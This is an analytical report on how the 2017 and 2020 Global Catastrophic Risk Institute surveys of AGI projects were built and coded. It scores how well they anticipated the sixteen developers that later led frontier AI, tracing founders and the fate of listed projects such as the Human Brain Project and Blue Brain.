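# How the 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects compare with the companies that came to lead frontier AI

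## What the two surveys recorded and how they were made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains, much as people do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do very little else. AI researchers initially aimed to build general intelligence, but it proved so hard that most turned to narrower systems with quicker practical uses. Some university groups, companies and lone programmers kept trying.

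In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation that studies threats to human civilisation, published *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. In it, Seth Baum, the institute's executive director, counted 45 AGI projects (Baum, 2017). Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely for *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and counted 72.

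A few companies have since come to lead the field, and readers can use the catalogues to check how visible those companies were beforehand. These are frontier developers, meaning organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best measured capability of the day. GCRI's researchers were instead looking for AGI projects, which they defined as groups that say they are building AGI, or that do research and development towards something considered AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). A project could qualify without having built anything impressive. For example, NDEYSS, one of the 72, was a page on a code-sharing site by a programmer who used a screen name and hoped eventually to upload human minds into machines. The researchers might also have left out a company that trained a leading model but didn't mention AGI.

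### What the surveys were for

Baum wrote in GCRI's newsletter, when he announced the first survey, that research on AGI risk, including his own institute's, had been "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs". Scholars were debating races between AGI developers, treaties to restrain them and review boards to oversee them, without knowing how many developers there were or where they worked. Baum presented his findings in the paper's abstract as an empirical basis for studying AGI research and as a guide for policy.

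Fitzgerald and colleagues drew their questions from that earlier literature, and most of what they recorded relates to a particular argument in it. In 2016, Armstrong and colleagues had published a game-theoretic model in which the danger of a race to AGI grows with the number of projects, how strongly each prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and how evenly matched they are. The survey therefore counted the projects, recorded their goals and estimated their size. It recorded military links because Carl Shulman had suggested in 2009 that states might seek AGI for military dominance. It recorded where projects were based because location matters a good deal to the prospects of both the international treaty Grant Wilson had proposed and Matthew Scherer's scheme for regulation by the United States government. It also recorded whether projects released their code as open source. Nick Bostrom thought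 that open-source code could make the race closer, while Ben Goertzel, who led two of the listed projects, preferred it to development inside large corporations.

The researchers did not try to work out who would build AGI first. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought a project's capability was arguably more important than its size, but they left assessing capability to later work because projects often do not publish details of their talent, funding and computing power, and because experts disagreed about which technical approaches could succeed. They used size as a rough stand-in for capability and warned that it might mislead. They also acknowledged that a small, underfunded group might build AGI first by luck.

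In both surveys, GCRI set out to identify every active AGI project, whereas eleven earlier surveys had picked out noteworthy examples and compared their technical designs. The absence of a later leader counts against the GCRI surveys only if the organisation existed at the time and met their definition. The surveys did not aim to predict which projects would succeed, so a listed project that later came to nothing is not a failed prediction.

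### Finding and sorting the projects

The 2017 search began with the writings of people who already called their work AGI. According to GCRI's web summary of *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum went through eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences, the eleven technical surveys and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, drew on what he already knew, and followed up the papers and web pages he found along the way.

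Fitzgerald and colleagues started from the 2017 list, read the journal and the proceedings for 2018 to 2020, and repeated the keyword searches. They also added Crunchbase (a database of companies and their investors), GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code), and suggestions from readers of the first survey. One of those readers was Marek Rosa, the head of GoodAI, a Prague company on the list. The team collected most of its data between June and September 2020 and searched only in English. These methods were most likely to find people who used the vocabulary of AGI, whether in a conference paper or in a start-up's company profile.

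The researchers counted a candidate project as active in 2017 if it showed some visible sign of activity from 2015 to 2017, and as active in 2020 if it showed one from 2018 to 2020. A paper, a blog post or a change to a website was enough. The sign did not have to show progress on AGI, since a group may keep its research private. The researchers dated websites using the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. If a site had gone up in 2018 and gave 2016 as the project's starting date, they counted the project as active in both years.

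The 2020 survey included projects that were active at any point in its three-year window, even if the researchers knew they had since closed. Uber AI Labs is included, for example, although its entry records that Uber had recently shut it down. The total of 72 is therefore higher than the number of projects active on any one day.

Fitzgerald and colleagues then sorted the candidates into five groups.

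- Active AGI projects, in Appendix 1. Groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) entered this list only if they said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI.
- Inactive AGI projects, in Appendix 2. These had been active in 2015–2017 but showed no activity in 2018–2020, and the team had new information that affected their coding.
- Other notable projects, 69 of them, in Appendix 3. This is a mixed group of defunct AGI projects, work on related hardware or safety methods, and narrow-AI groups at large technology companies.
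- Other projects, 39 of them, in Appendix 4. These advertised a focus on AGI but gave little evidence of working on it. The researchers suspected that some used the term to attract attention.
- Candidates that the team judged not worth including at all.

The 2020 survey's statistics cover only the active projects and those that had been active in 2017. Twelve of the original 45 projects had become inactive by 2020, but Appendix 2 lists only four of them, along with one project new to the survey, so the dropouts can't be counted from that appendix alone. Under the sorting rule, the other eight belong among the notable projects because their coding had not changed.

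Brain emulations, which are computer models of biological brains, counted as a type of AGI, though some researchers treat them separately. Including them put two neuroscience projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, in the top size class beside DeepMind and OpenAI. The whole exercise required such judgements. Fitzgerald and colleagues borrowed Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set" and invited readers to examine the data and interpret it for themselves.

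### The seven attributes

For every project that passed, the researchers read what it had published about itself, press coverage and other public sources, and sorted the information into fixed categories, a process social scientists call coding. Both surveys coded the same seven attributes. The codes below follow the 2020 rules of Fitzgerald and colleagues.

| Attribute | Possible codes | Basis for the code |
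|---|---|---|
| Type of institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation, none | Legal form of the host; a project may have more than one type |
| Open source | Yes, restricted, no | Some AGI-related code online; code on request only; neither |
| Military connections | Yes, no, unspecified | Any military funding or collaboration counts; "no" requires a statement from the project |
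| Nationality | One lead country, any number of partner countries | Seat of the leadership; other offices and formal partners |
| Stated goals | Animal welfare, ecocentrism, humanitarianism, intellectualism, profit, transhumanism, unspecified | Explicit statements by the project or its members; several goals possible |
| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified | Dedicated efforts; acknowledgement without such efforts; rejection of the concern; too little evidence |
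| Size | Small, small-medium, medium, medium-large, large | About 5 or fewer full-time staff; 5–15; 15–30; 30–50; 50 or more |

Under type of institution, "public" means that a corporation issues public stock and "private" that it does not. The code follows the owner. Maluuba, a Montréal start-up, counts as a public corporation because Microsoft had bought it, and Uber AI Labs moved from private to public between the two surveys. "None" covers projects without any formal home, many of them on GitHub. (The report defines academic institutions as those that conduct "secondary education", but its examples are colleges and universities, and that is how the researchers applied the code.)

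When coding engagement on safety, the researchers gave evidence of engagement precedence over dismissal. They coded a project as active if it had dedicated safety efforts, even if it also argued that safety fears were misguided, and as moderate if it acknowledged some safety issues and dismissed others. For example, they coded Susaro, a small company led by Richard Loosemore, as active. Its website promised systems with unprecedented safety built in, though Loosemore had written that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was logically incoherent. The "dismissive" category is small because it includes only projects that dismissed safety concerns and showed no engagement with them. "Unspecified" means only that the researchers could not find enough information to make a judgement, so a project in this category might have done safety work in private.

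The researchers judged a project's size by its staff numbers, part-time workers, outside collaborators, publications, funding and achievements in AGI, so they did not automatically put a project with twelve employees in the band for five to fifteen. If a project published no staff list, they looked for its employees on LinkedIn. For organisations that mixed AGI with other work, they tried to estimate the size of the AGI part alone, which is why Tencent AI Lab, an arm of one of China's largest technology companies, appears as small-medium. The scale has no step above "large", so a laboratory of sixty people and one of six thousand would receive the same code.

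Only explicit statements counted as evidence of a project's goals. A company that sold products but never named profit as the purpose of its AGI was not coded as having profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that their figures probably understate that motive.

### From text to codes: the OpenAI entry

OpenAI, for example, which appears on both lists, clearly qualified as an AGI project because its website carried the tagline "Discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence".

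OpenAI started as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from technology investors. In 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company owned by the nonprofit and with a cap on its profits, to raise more money. The 2017 survey had classified OpenAI only as a nonprofit. Because of the new company, Fitzgerald and colleagues classified it as both a nonprofit and a private corporation.

The entry for open source is yes because some of OpenAI's code was on GitHub. Under the table's rule, it would have been yes no matter how much else OpenAI kept private. The researchers found no conclusive evidence about military connections, so they marked that entry as unspecified. The lead country is the United States.

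OpenAI's entry lists as partners Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019 to develop AGI, and DeepMind, which had collaborated with OpenAI on safety research. DeepMind is based in London, and the 2020 rules allow a partner institution's location to count as a partner country, but the entry lists no partner countries for OpenAI. The coders may have thought the tie too loose to matter, or they may have missed it.

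The team coded OpenAI's goals as humanitarian, citing two statements on OpenAI's own pages that AGI should lead to a good outcome for people and that its benefits should reach everyone as widely and evenly as possible. OpenAI had just added a for-profit arm, but the team did not add the code for profit because it had found no statement that profit was the aim. It coded OpenAI as active on safety because of OpenAI's promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" and its joint work with DeepMind. It coded the project's size as large, without a staff number to support this.

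Much of the OpenAI entry is OpenAI's description of itself, with the joint research with DeepMind as the main exception. This is because both surveys relied on openly published information, and the researchers did not interview anyone at the projects or inspect their work. The entry names none of the AI models that OpenAI had trained.

### Three datasets

Nearly all of the 60 per cent rise in the published totals, from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020, comes from a better search. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised this, so they applied their new methods to 2017 as well as to 2020, which produced three sets of projects.

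| Dataset | Projects | How the total arises | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 original | 45 | The projects in the 2017 survey | 30 |
| 2017 updated | 70 | The original 45, plus 24 found later and still active in 2020, plus 1 found later and inactive by 2020 | 36 |
| 2020 | 72 | 33 of the original 45, plus the same 24, plus 15 that became active after 2017 | 37 |

Of the 70 projects now known to have been active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020. Of these, 33 were on the original list and 24 were identified later. Thirteen projects had dropped out and 15 had joined, so the field grew from 70 projects to 72, counted the same way at both dates.

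The search methods explain the rest. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. The 2017 methods would have found only the other 13. Together with the 33 survivors, they would have made a 2020 list of 46 projects, one more than Baum found in 2017. The total of 46 is calculated here and does not appear in the report.

Even the counts of 70 and 72 projects are not fully comparable. The 2017 count includes six projects that had no public presence that year, which Fitzgerald and colleagues found only because websites that appeared later gave an earlier starting date. The 2020 count could not include projects that were still hidden, and the team guessed that there might be about six of those too. The 2017 count may also have missed some projects, because the team could not search Crunchbase and GitHub as they stood in 2017. They thought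 this effect was small, since profiles tend to stay online after a project ends.

The coding rules also changed between the surveys. In 2017 Baum estimated size informally, without fixed bands, and was readier to count a collaborator as a partner. The 2020 report therefore recodes the original 45 projects under its own rules, and these recoded figures are the right ones to compare with the later data. The change matters most for size. GCRI named DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI as the three largest projects in 2017, while four of the same 45 count as large under the 2020 bands.

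Fitzgerald and colleagues changed 46 codes. They attributed 22 of the changes to the projects themselves, 18 to the new rules and 6 to errors or oversights in the first survey. Forty-five projects with seven attributes each make 315 codes, so the acknowledged errors come to about 2 per cent. That rate is low, but it includes only the mistakes the team noticed. The 2020 report also has mistakes of its own. For example, it lists WILLIAM, a Ukrainian project, as a nonprofit, but its discussion of goals counts WILLIAM among the corporate projects that reject profit.

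The report also gives two totals for projects active in 2020, 72 in the main text and 70 in the introduction to Appendix 1. The figure of 72 is better supported, because the numbered list in the main text has 72 entries and the counts for the five size classes add up to 72. The 70 may be left over from a draft, or it may be the updated total for 2017, put there by mistake.

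## Which of today's leading developers the surveys had listed

### Two lists of later leaders

Checking the surveys against later events requires deciding which developers became the leaders, and test results are one way to decide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

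Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set a record on the index since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and these three make up the narrow list of leaders. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI described GPT-4's stay at the top as a record run. Epoch AI also keeps a table of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The table starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and, up to early September 2026, contains only models from the same three developers.

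Some of the records were close. Epoch AI gave o1 a score of 142.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that overtook it in March 2025, a score of 144.6, with overlapping margins of error. But Google's place doesn't depend on that result alone. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in November 2025, and even the bottom of that model's range was above GPT-5's score of 150.

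A list of record-setters leaves out developers that came close. By July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had come within about a month of the frontier's trend line. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and a minimum of four. (This counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as part of an American company.) Most people would still consider a developer four months behind the best in the world a leading one.

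The broad list therefore adds thirteen developers with current general-purpose models of their own. Four are American: Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral is French. The other eight are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (still widely known as Zhipu), MiniMax, Xiaomi, Tencent and Baidu. No official register of such companies exists, so the choice of sixteen is a judgement, and other reasonable choices would give somewhat different scores.

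### Where the sixteen appear

The table sorts the sixteen developers by how Fitzgerald and colleagues dealt with them in the 2020 survey.

| Developer | Began | Treatment in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Has its own entry |
| Google | 1998 | Has an entry for DeepMind, which began in 2010 |
| Meta | 2004 | Has an entry for CommAI |
| Microsoft | 1975 | Has an entry for Microsoft Research AI |
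| Tencent | 1998 | Has an entry for Tencent AI Lab |
| Baidu | 2000 | Has an entry for Baidu Research |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Team searched and found no AGI project |
| Amazon | 1994 | Team searched and found no AGI project |
| Zhipu | 2019 | No project on the list |
| Xiaomi | 2010 | No project on the list |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Did not yet exist |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Did not yet exist |
| Mistral | 2023 | Did not yet exist |
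| xAI | 2023 | Did not yet exist |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Did not yet exist |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Did not yet exist |

Google's entry is for DeepMind, a laboratory it bought in 2014. DeepMind is much more closely connected to Google's current models than CommAI is to Meta's. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini, and Epoch AI lists it as the model's developer. It is therefore reasonable to say that the surveys had listed Gemini's developer itself.

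Zhipu and Xiaomi are not among the 45 projects in the 2017 survey or the 72 active projects in the 2020 survey. A mention among the notable or other projects in the appendices does not count as a listing here.

The 2017 survey already listed all six of the projects that belong to later leaders. It also had a second Microsoft entry, for Maluuba, which Microsoft had dissolved by 2020. The wider search for the 2020 survey added 39 projects, including some by small start-ups and solitary programmers, but none from any of the sixteen developers.

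### The score

Coverage is the share of later frontier developers that a survey had listed. A strict count includes only OpenAI and Google, whose listed organisations went on to build the leading models. A generous count also includes Meta, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, because each had a research unit on the list. This report calculates the figures below from the surveys' entries, and GCRI has published no such score.

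| Developers in the comparison | Strict coverage | Generous coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list, all | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Narrow list, in existence by September 2020 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Broad list, all | 2 of 16 (13%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Broad list, in existence by September 2020 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Broad list, in existence by November 2017 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

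The last row applies to the 2017 survey and has a smaller denominator because Zhipu began in 2019. The rows limited to developers that existed at the time are the fairer test of the researchers' work, since nobody could have listed Anthropic in September 2020.

The surveys listed every developer on the narrow list that existed at the time. This was not difficult, because Google had paid $650 million for DeepMind, OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges, and both said openly that they wanted to build general AI. A reader of the technology press asked to name two AGI companies in 2017 would probably have named these two. The broad list is a better test of how far the researchers' searches reached, and the surveys' coverage of it ranges from poor to fair, depending on what counts as a listing.

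The list is so short that adding or removing one developer changes the coverage figure considerably. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a good claim to be on the broad list, and some people would add Nvidia and Apple. All three existed in 2020, but none has an entry among the 72, although the researchers did search Apple. Adding them would reduce generous coverage of existing developers from 6 of 10 to 6 of 13. Leaving out Microsoft because its products have relied heavily on OpenAI's models would reduce it to 5 of 9.

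The surveys covered American companies better than Chinese ones. The broad list includes five American developers that existed in 2020, and all but Amazon have an entry on the generous count. It also includes five Chinese developers that existed then, but only Tencent and Baidu have entries. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that their English-only searches were especially likely to miss projects that worked in other languages. That may explain the absence of Zhipu and Xiaomi, but not that of Alibaba, which the researchers looked at carefully.

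### Whether a research unit should count for its parent

The generous score depends on the four research units. CommAI is the most doubtful of them. Facebook, as Meta then called itself, ran the project inside its research laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and described its aim as making general-purpose agents that would be useful to people in everyday life. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded it as medium-sized, with work in five countries. (They name Marco Baroni and Tomas Mikolov as the leaders of FAIR as a whole. Baroni and Mikolov led CommAI; it was Yann LeCun who had set up FAIR.)

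CommAI's main product was a software environment in which a program could learn tasks by exchanging messages and receiving rewards. GoodAI, the Prague company on the list, used it in a public contest called the General AI Challenge. Meta instead became a leading developer through LLaMA, a language model that FAIR released in February 2023 after training it on an enormous quantity of text. The CommAI environment had no obvious influence on LLaMA, though at least one researcher, Armand Joulin, worked on both.

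Microsoft Research AI was much bigger. Microsoft announced it in July 2017, four months before the first survey came out. It brought together more than 100 researchers from different branches of AI under Eric Horvitz. Its stated aims included developing "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence", but Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that much of its work was not specifically about AGI. They classed it as medium-large, a size they gave to only one other project.

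Microsoft's researchers later made Phi, a family of small language models, but the company owed its position in AI mainly to its partnership with OpenAI. Its later flagship models came from a separate division, and Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, to run that division in 2024. The 2020 survey's entry on OpenAI, which records Microsoft's $1 billion investment, was a better guide to Microsoft's future than its entry on Microsoft.

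The 2020 survey listed Tencent AI Lab because of Juewu, a program that beat top players of the multiplayer battle game Honor of Kings in 2019. Tencent announced that Juewu would ultimately help it develop AGI, though the laboratory's website did not mention an interest in AGI. Tencent's later general-purpose models, called Hunyuan, are language models, but the survey entry does not discuss language.

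Baidu Research had claimed to be working on AGI in 2018, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found that AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme there by 2020. They reported that Baidu had built a system able to understand sentences it had not seen before, which makes its case stronger than Tencent's, whose entry does not mention language. In 2019 Baidu had also released the first of its Ernie language models, the family to which its current models belong, but the entry does not mention Ernie. If an entry only has to credit a developer with some language research, the strict score on the broad list rises from 2 of 16 to 3 of 16.

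Whether these four should count depends on what a reader wants from the survey. A government official looking in 2020 for companies to contact about AGI would have found Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu on the list. For that purpose, CommAI was as useful as any other entry. An investor or historian trying to learn which research would lead to the most capable models would have learned almost nothing from that entry.

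Another reason to be cautious about the generous score is that these companies were so large, and did so many kinds of AI research, that some part of each was likely to fit the definition of an AGI project. The 2020 set has six projects in public corporations: DeepMind, the four research units and Uber AI Labs. Five of the six parent companies are on today's broad list. Those five had the money to start again when language models became successful, whatever their AGI researchers had been doing in 2020. The strict score is therefore the better measure of foresight.

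### Zhipu and Xiaomi

Neither company was secret. Zhipu grew out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, best known at the time for AMiner, a search engine for academic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed the China Brain Project, a government neuroscience programme, with Tsinghua as a partner, and noted the university's Tianjic chip as hardware that might be useful for AGI. They had apparently not come across Zhipu, which was a year old and had most of its public presence in Chinese.

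Xiaomi was well known in 2020 for phones and household devices. It had an AI laboratory, but its first widely used general-purpose language models came several years later. It had probably published nothing by 2020 that would have met the survey's definition, so its omission is less likely to have been a mistake than Zhipu's.

### Where the newcomers came from

Six of the sixteen developers started after the researchers had collected most of their data. Three of the six (Anthropic, xAI and Mistral) have founders who came directly from listed organisations or from the laboratories that housed listed projects.

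The clearest case is Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, after both surveys. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research while the survey team was at work in the summer of 2020. He left that December and started Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other OpenAI colleagues, including Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on the language model GPT-3. Fitzgerald and colleagues did name Amodei, the future head of one of the three leading developers, but only in a citation in another project's entry, where they used a 2017 piece by him and his co-authors as evidence that DeepMind and OpenAI were partners.

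The three founders of Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, came from two organisations in the survey. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix at Meta, where both co-wrote the LLaMA paper. They started the company in Paris in 2023. The 2020 survey's nationality column had already listed France as a partner country for both DeepMind and CommAI, because their parent companies had research offices there.

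Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He introduced xAI in 2023 with a founding team that had previously worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto. Musk had bought Twitter in 2022, and he merged it into xAI in 2025. Twitter was one of seven large corporations that Fitzgerald and colleagues had searched for their survey without finding an AGI project.

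The other three newcomers are Chinese, and their links to the list are weak or absent. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, spent time at Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory during his doctorate in the United States. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, came from SenseTime, a Chinese image-recognition company that is not among the 72. DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in the mid-2010s to trade shares using machine learning.

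Coverage is higher if descent from a listed organisation counts. All three developers on the narrow list then qualify, as do nine of the sixteen on the broad list: the six with entries, plus Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. However, nobody could have calculated this score in 2020. It shows that DeepMind, OpenAI and a few corporate laboratories employed many of the people who would later matter, but not that the surveys had anticipated the companies those people would start.

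### Hidden projects and new ones

Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that their count of 72 projects was a lower bound. They guessed that about six more were still hidden, because they had found six that were active in 2017 without a website.

One of the six, the Russian laboratory Mind Simulation, gave 2014 as its starting date and launched its site in 2020. DeepBrainz, an Indian company, started in 2015 and went online in 2019. The other four, Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, Mindtrace and Olbrain, launched their sites in 2018. Some of these groups may have kept quiet while they developed a product, and others may have been slow to put up a website.

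An estimate based on these six is rough and probably too low, because it leaves out any project that was active in 2017 but still undiscovered in 2020. The method also doesn't measure the projects' importance. The team coded three of the six as small and three as small-medium, so it thought none had much more than about fifteen full-time staff.

Hidden projects do not explain the gaps in coverage. Ten of the sixteen developers have no entry, even on the generous count. Six of these did not yet exist. The researchers had searched Alibaba and Amazon and found nothing that met their definition. Zhipu and Xiaomi were operating in public. High-Flyer came closest to being a hidden leader. It had built a large computing cluster for its trading research by 2020 but did not announce an AGI laboratory until 2023.

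Readers could use the 2020 survey to estimate how many newcomers to expect, even though it could not name companies that did not exist yet. Of its 72 projects, 15, or 21 per cent, had joined since 2017. If that rate had continued for two more three-year periods, about 37 per cent of the field in 2026 would have started since the 2020 survey. Among the sixteen developers on the broad list, 6, or 38 per cent, did. The close match is partly luck, since the 72 were mostly tiny projects and the sixteen are some of the best-funded organisations in the world. Still, the data gave readers good reason to expect that many of the later leaders would be newcomers.

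Predicting where leading developers would come from is harder, because growing out of a listed project was fairly common and was no sign of future success. The 2020 survey contains several examples. Patrick Hammer, who had worked on NARS, a reasoning system at Temple University, created a variant of it called ANSNA. Paul Rosenbloom had helped to lead Soar, one of the oldest projects on the list, before he led Sigma at the University of Southern California. Neither ANSNA nor Sigma became a leading developer.

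Anthropic became a leading developer, but many other companies founded by former DeepMind and OpenAI staff did not, so a forecaster in 2020 could not have picked out the future leaders by their founders' previous employers alone. Suleyman left Google and co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, but Microsoft hired him and most of his staff in 2024. Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice-president, lost much of its team to Amazon the same year.

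The surveys' seven attributes also describe institutions, but new companies start when particular people decide to leave existing ones. To anticipate Anthropic, the researchers would have needed to know who was leading OpenAI's most important research, whether those people agreed with OpenAI's direction, and whether they could raise enough money to compete with it. Almost none of that was public in the summer of 2020.

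## What became of the other listed projects

If only DeepMind and OpenAI count, 2 of the 72 projects listed in the 2020 survey became frontier developers, a hit rate of about 3 per cent. Including the research units of Meta, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu raises the count to 6, or about 8 per cent, although those companies mostly became leaders by other routes. These rates and the other calculations in this section come from counting the survey's entries.

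The wider search lowered the rate. Baum's original 45 projects included the same two leaders, a rate of about 4 per cent on the strict count. Fitzgerald and colleagues added 39 projects, none of which were leaders even on the generous count. They noted that big projects are easier to find, and thought the first survey might have missed only one medium-sized or larger project, a New York company called Graphen.

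Some of the 72 projects had ended or nearly ended before the report came out. Uber had closed its AI laboratory, and the founder of Brain2Bot, a Nevada company that wanted to give machines "heart & soul", had stopped running it in 2019. The founder of Astrum, a Canadian start-up, had taken a job elsewhere, which may have left Astrum with no full-time staff. Removing these three barely changes the strict rate, which becomes 2 of 69.

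### Narrowing the list by size and type

A reader in 2020 could have shortened the list using the survey's own codes. Size would have helped most.

| Size code in 2020 | Projects | Leaders, strict count | Leaders, generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium-large | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Small-medium | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Small | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The four large projects were Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI. Keeping only these raises the strict hit rate from 3 to 50 per cent without excluding any leader. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were academic, while DeepMind belonged to a corporation and OpenAI was partly corporate. DeepMind and OpenAI were therefore the only large corporate projects.

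This result is weak evidence that size and corporate form predicted success, because it depends on choosing the filter after learning the outcome. Other filters would have worked just as well. For example, DeepMind and OpenAI were the only large projects coded as active on safety and the only ones whose stated goals were purely humanitarian. Four projects can form two pairs in only three ways, so even an irrelevant attribute that split them evenly would have a one in three chance of pairing the two leaders. A reader with seven attributes to try would have a good chance of finding one that paired them.

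The filter's results also depend on the date. In 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, a search for large corporate projects would have returned only DeepMind.

A looser rule is a fairer test of how much the codes could have helped. Someone who suspected that staff and commercial backing mattered might have picked every project that was at least medium-sized and wholly or partly corporate. Thirteen projects fit that rule: DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft Research AI, Vicarious, CommAI, Cyc, GoodAI, Graphen, NNAISENSE, Sanctuary AI, SingularityNET, Soar and Uber AI Labs. Two of them (15 per cent) became leaders on the strict count and four (31 per cent) on the generous one. The rule does much better than picking at random from the full list, but most of the picks would still have been wrong.

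### The two brain simulations

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), started both large projects that did not come to lead frontier AI. Both finished their planned work without producing a general-purpose AI system.

The Human Brain Project ran from October 2013 to September 2023. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's booklet marking its end, lists three aims it set in 2012. The first two were to better explain how the brain works and to find ways of treating brain diseases. The third, and the only one close to AGI, was to develop "brain-like computing technologies".

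*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the project's results for the European Commission. The project had received €607 million in EU funding, involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions, and generated over 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. Its main product was EBRAINS, an online platform where neuroscientists share data, software and computing time. It also produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and simulation software that doctors were testing in a clinical trial for epilepsy treatment. The work nearest to AI included two computing systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose hardware imitates networks of neurons, and energy-efficient models for vision and robotics.

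The Commission had funded the project and the panel praised it generously, so the panel's claims of "transformative impact" should be read with some caution. Fitzgerald and colleagues had recorded that the project was reorganised after long criticism. But the panel listed no general-purpose AI system, and such a friendly panel had every reason to mention one if the project had built it.

Blue Brain was narrower and lasted longer, from 2005 to the end of 2024, according to EPFL's *Blue Brain Project*. It aimed to reconstruct a mouse brain in software, cell by cell. EPFL's *Press Resources* lists 70 million modelled neurons, 88 billion modelled connections between them and more than 280 papers. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many.

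When the project closed, EPFL used the phrase "mission accomplished", which it explained in *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* as having overcome most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. That is an achievement in neuroscience, but a model of a brain's cells is far from a machine that can reason. Markram and others have since continued the work through a nonprofit, the Open Brain Institute.

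These simulations also differ from the large neural models behind today's leading AI. Language model developers train a highly simplified neural network on text until it performs well. Blue Brain's researchers tried to reproduce the electrical behaviour of real cells, whether or not the result could do anything useful. Both projects had enough staff to count as large, but most of those people worked on neuroscience. In 2020, a reader who did not regard brain simulation as AGI could have identified the two leaders by size alone.

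### Reasoning systems, robots and small companies

Eleven other projects show some of what happened further down the list. Nine were medium-sized or medium-large and two were small-medium, so they are a poor guide to the 30 smallest projects. None has had a public assessment like the Human Brain Project's, so their later histories are less certain and come from scattered announcements, papers and code.

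| Project | Approach | Latest known state | Use of large neural models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious | Robot software inspired by the brain | Bought by an Alphabet company in 2022 | No longer a separate project |
| Uber AI Labs | Learning from less data than deep learning needs | Closed in 2020 | No longer exists |
| HTM (Numenta) | Software based on a theory of the neocortex | Brain research moved to a separate nonprofit in 2025 | Numenta has sold software for running them; the nonprofit pursues an alternative |
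| Cyc | Hand-written facts and logical rules | Still in business after its founder's death in 2023 | Not the core of the system |
| OpenCog | Several reasoning methods sharing one store of knowledge | In development in a new version, Hyperon | As one component |
| SingularityNET | Online market for AI programs | Active, and a backer of Hyperon | As one component |
| GoodAI | Agents that keep learning | Active in games and AI assistants | Yes, including OpenAI's |
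| NNAISENSE | Neural networks for industry | Unclear after 2023 | Published research on generative neural networks |
| Sanctuary AI | Human-like robots | Both founders had left by the end of 2024 | Yes, for robot control |
| Soar | Rules for choosing and carrying out actions | Continuing as research | As a source of knowledge in experiments |
| NARS | Reasoning with limited knowledge and computing power | Continuing as research | In an add-on |

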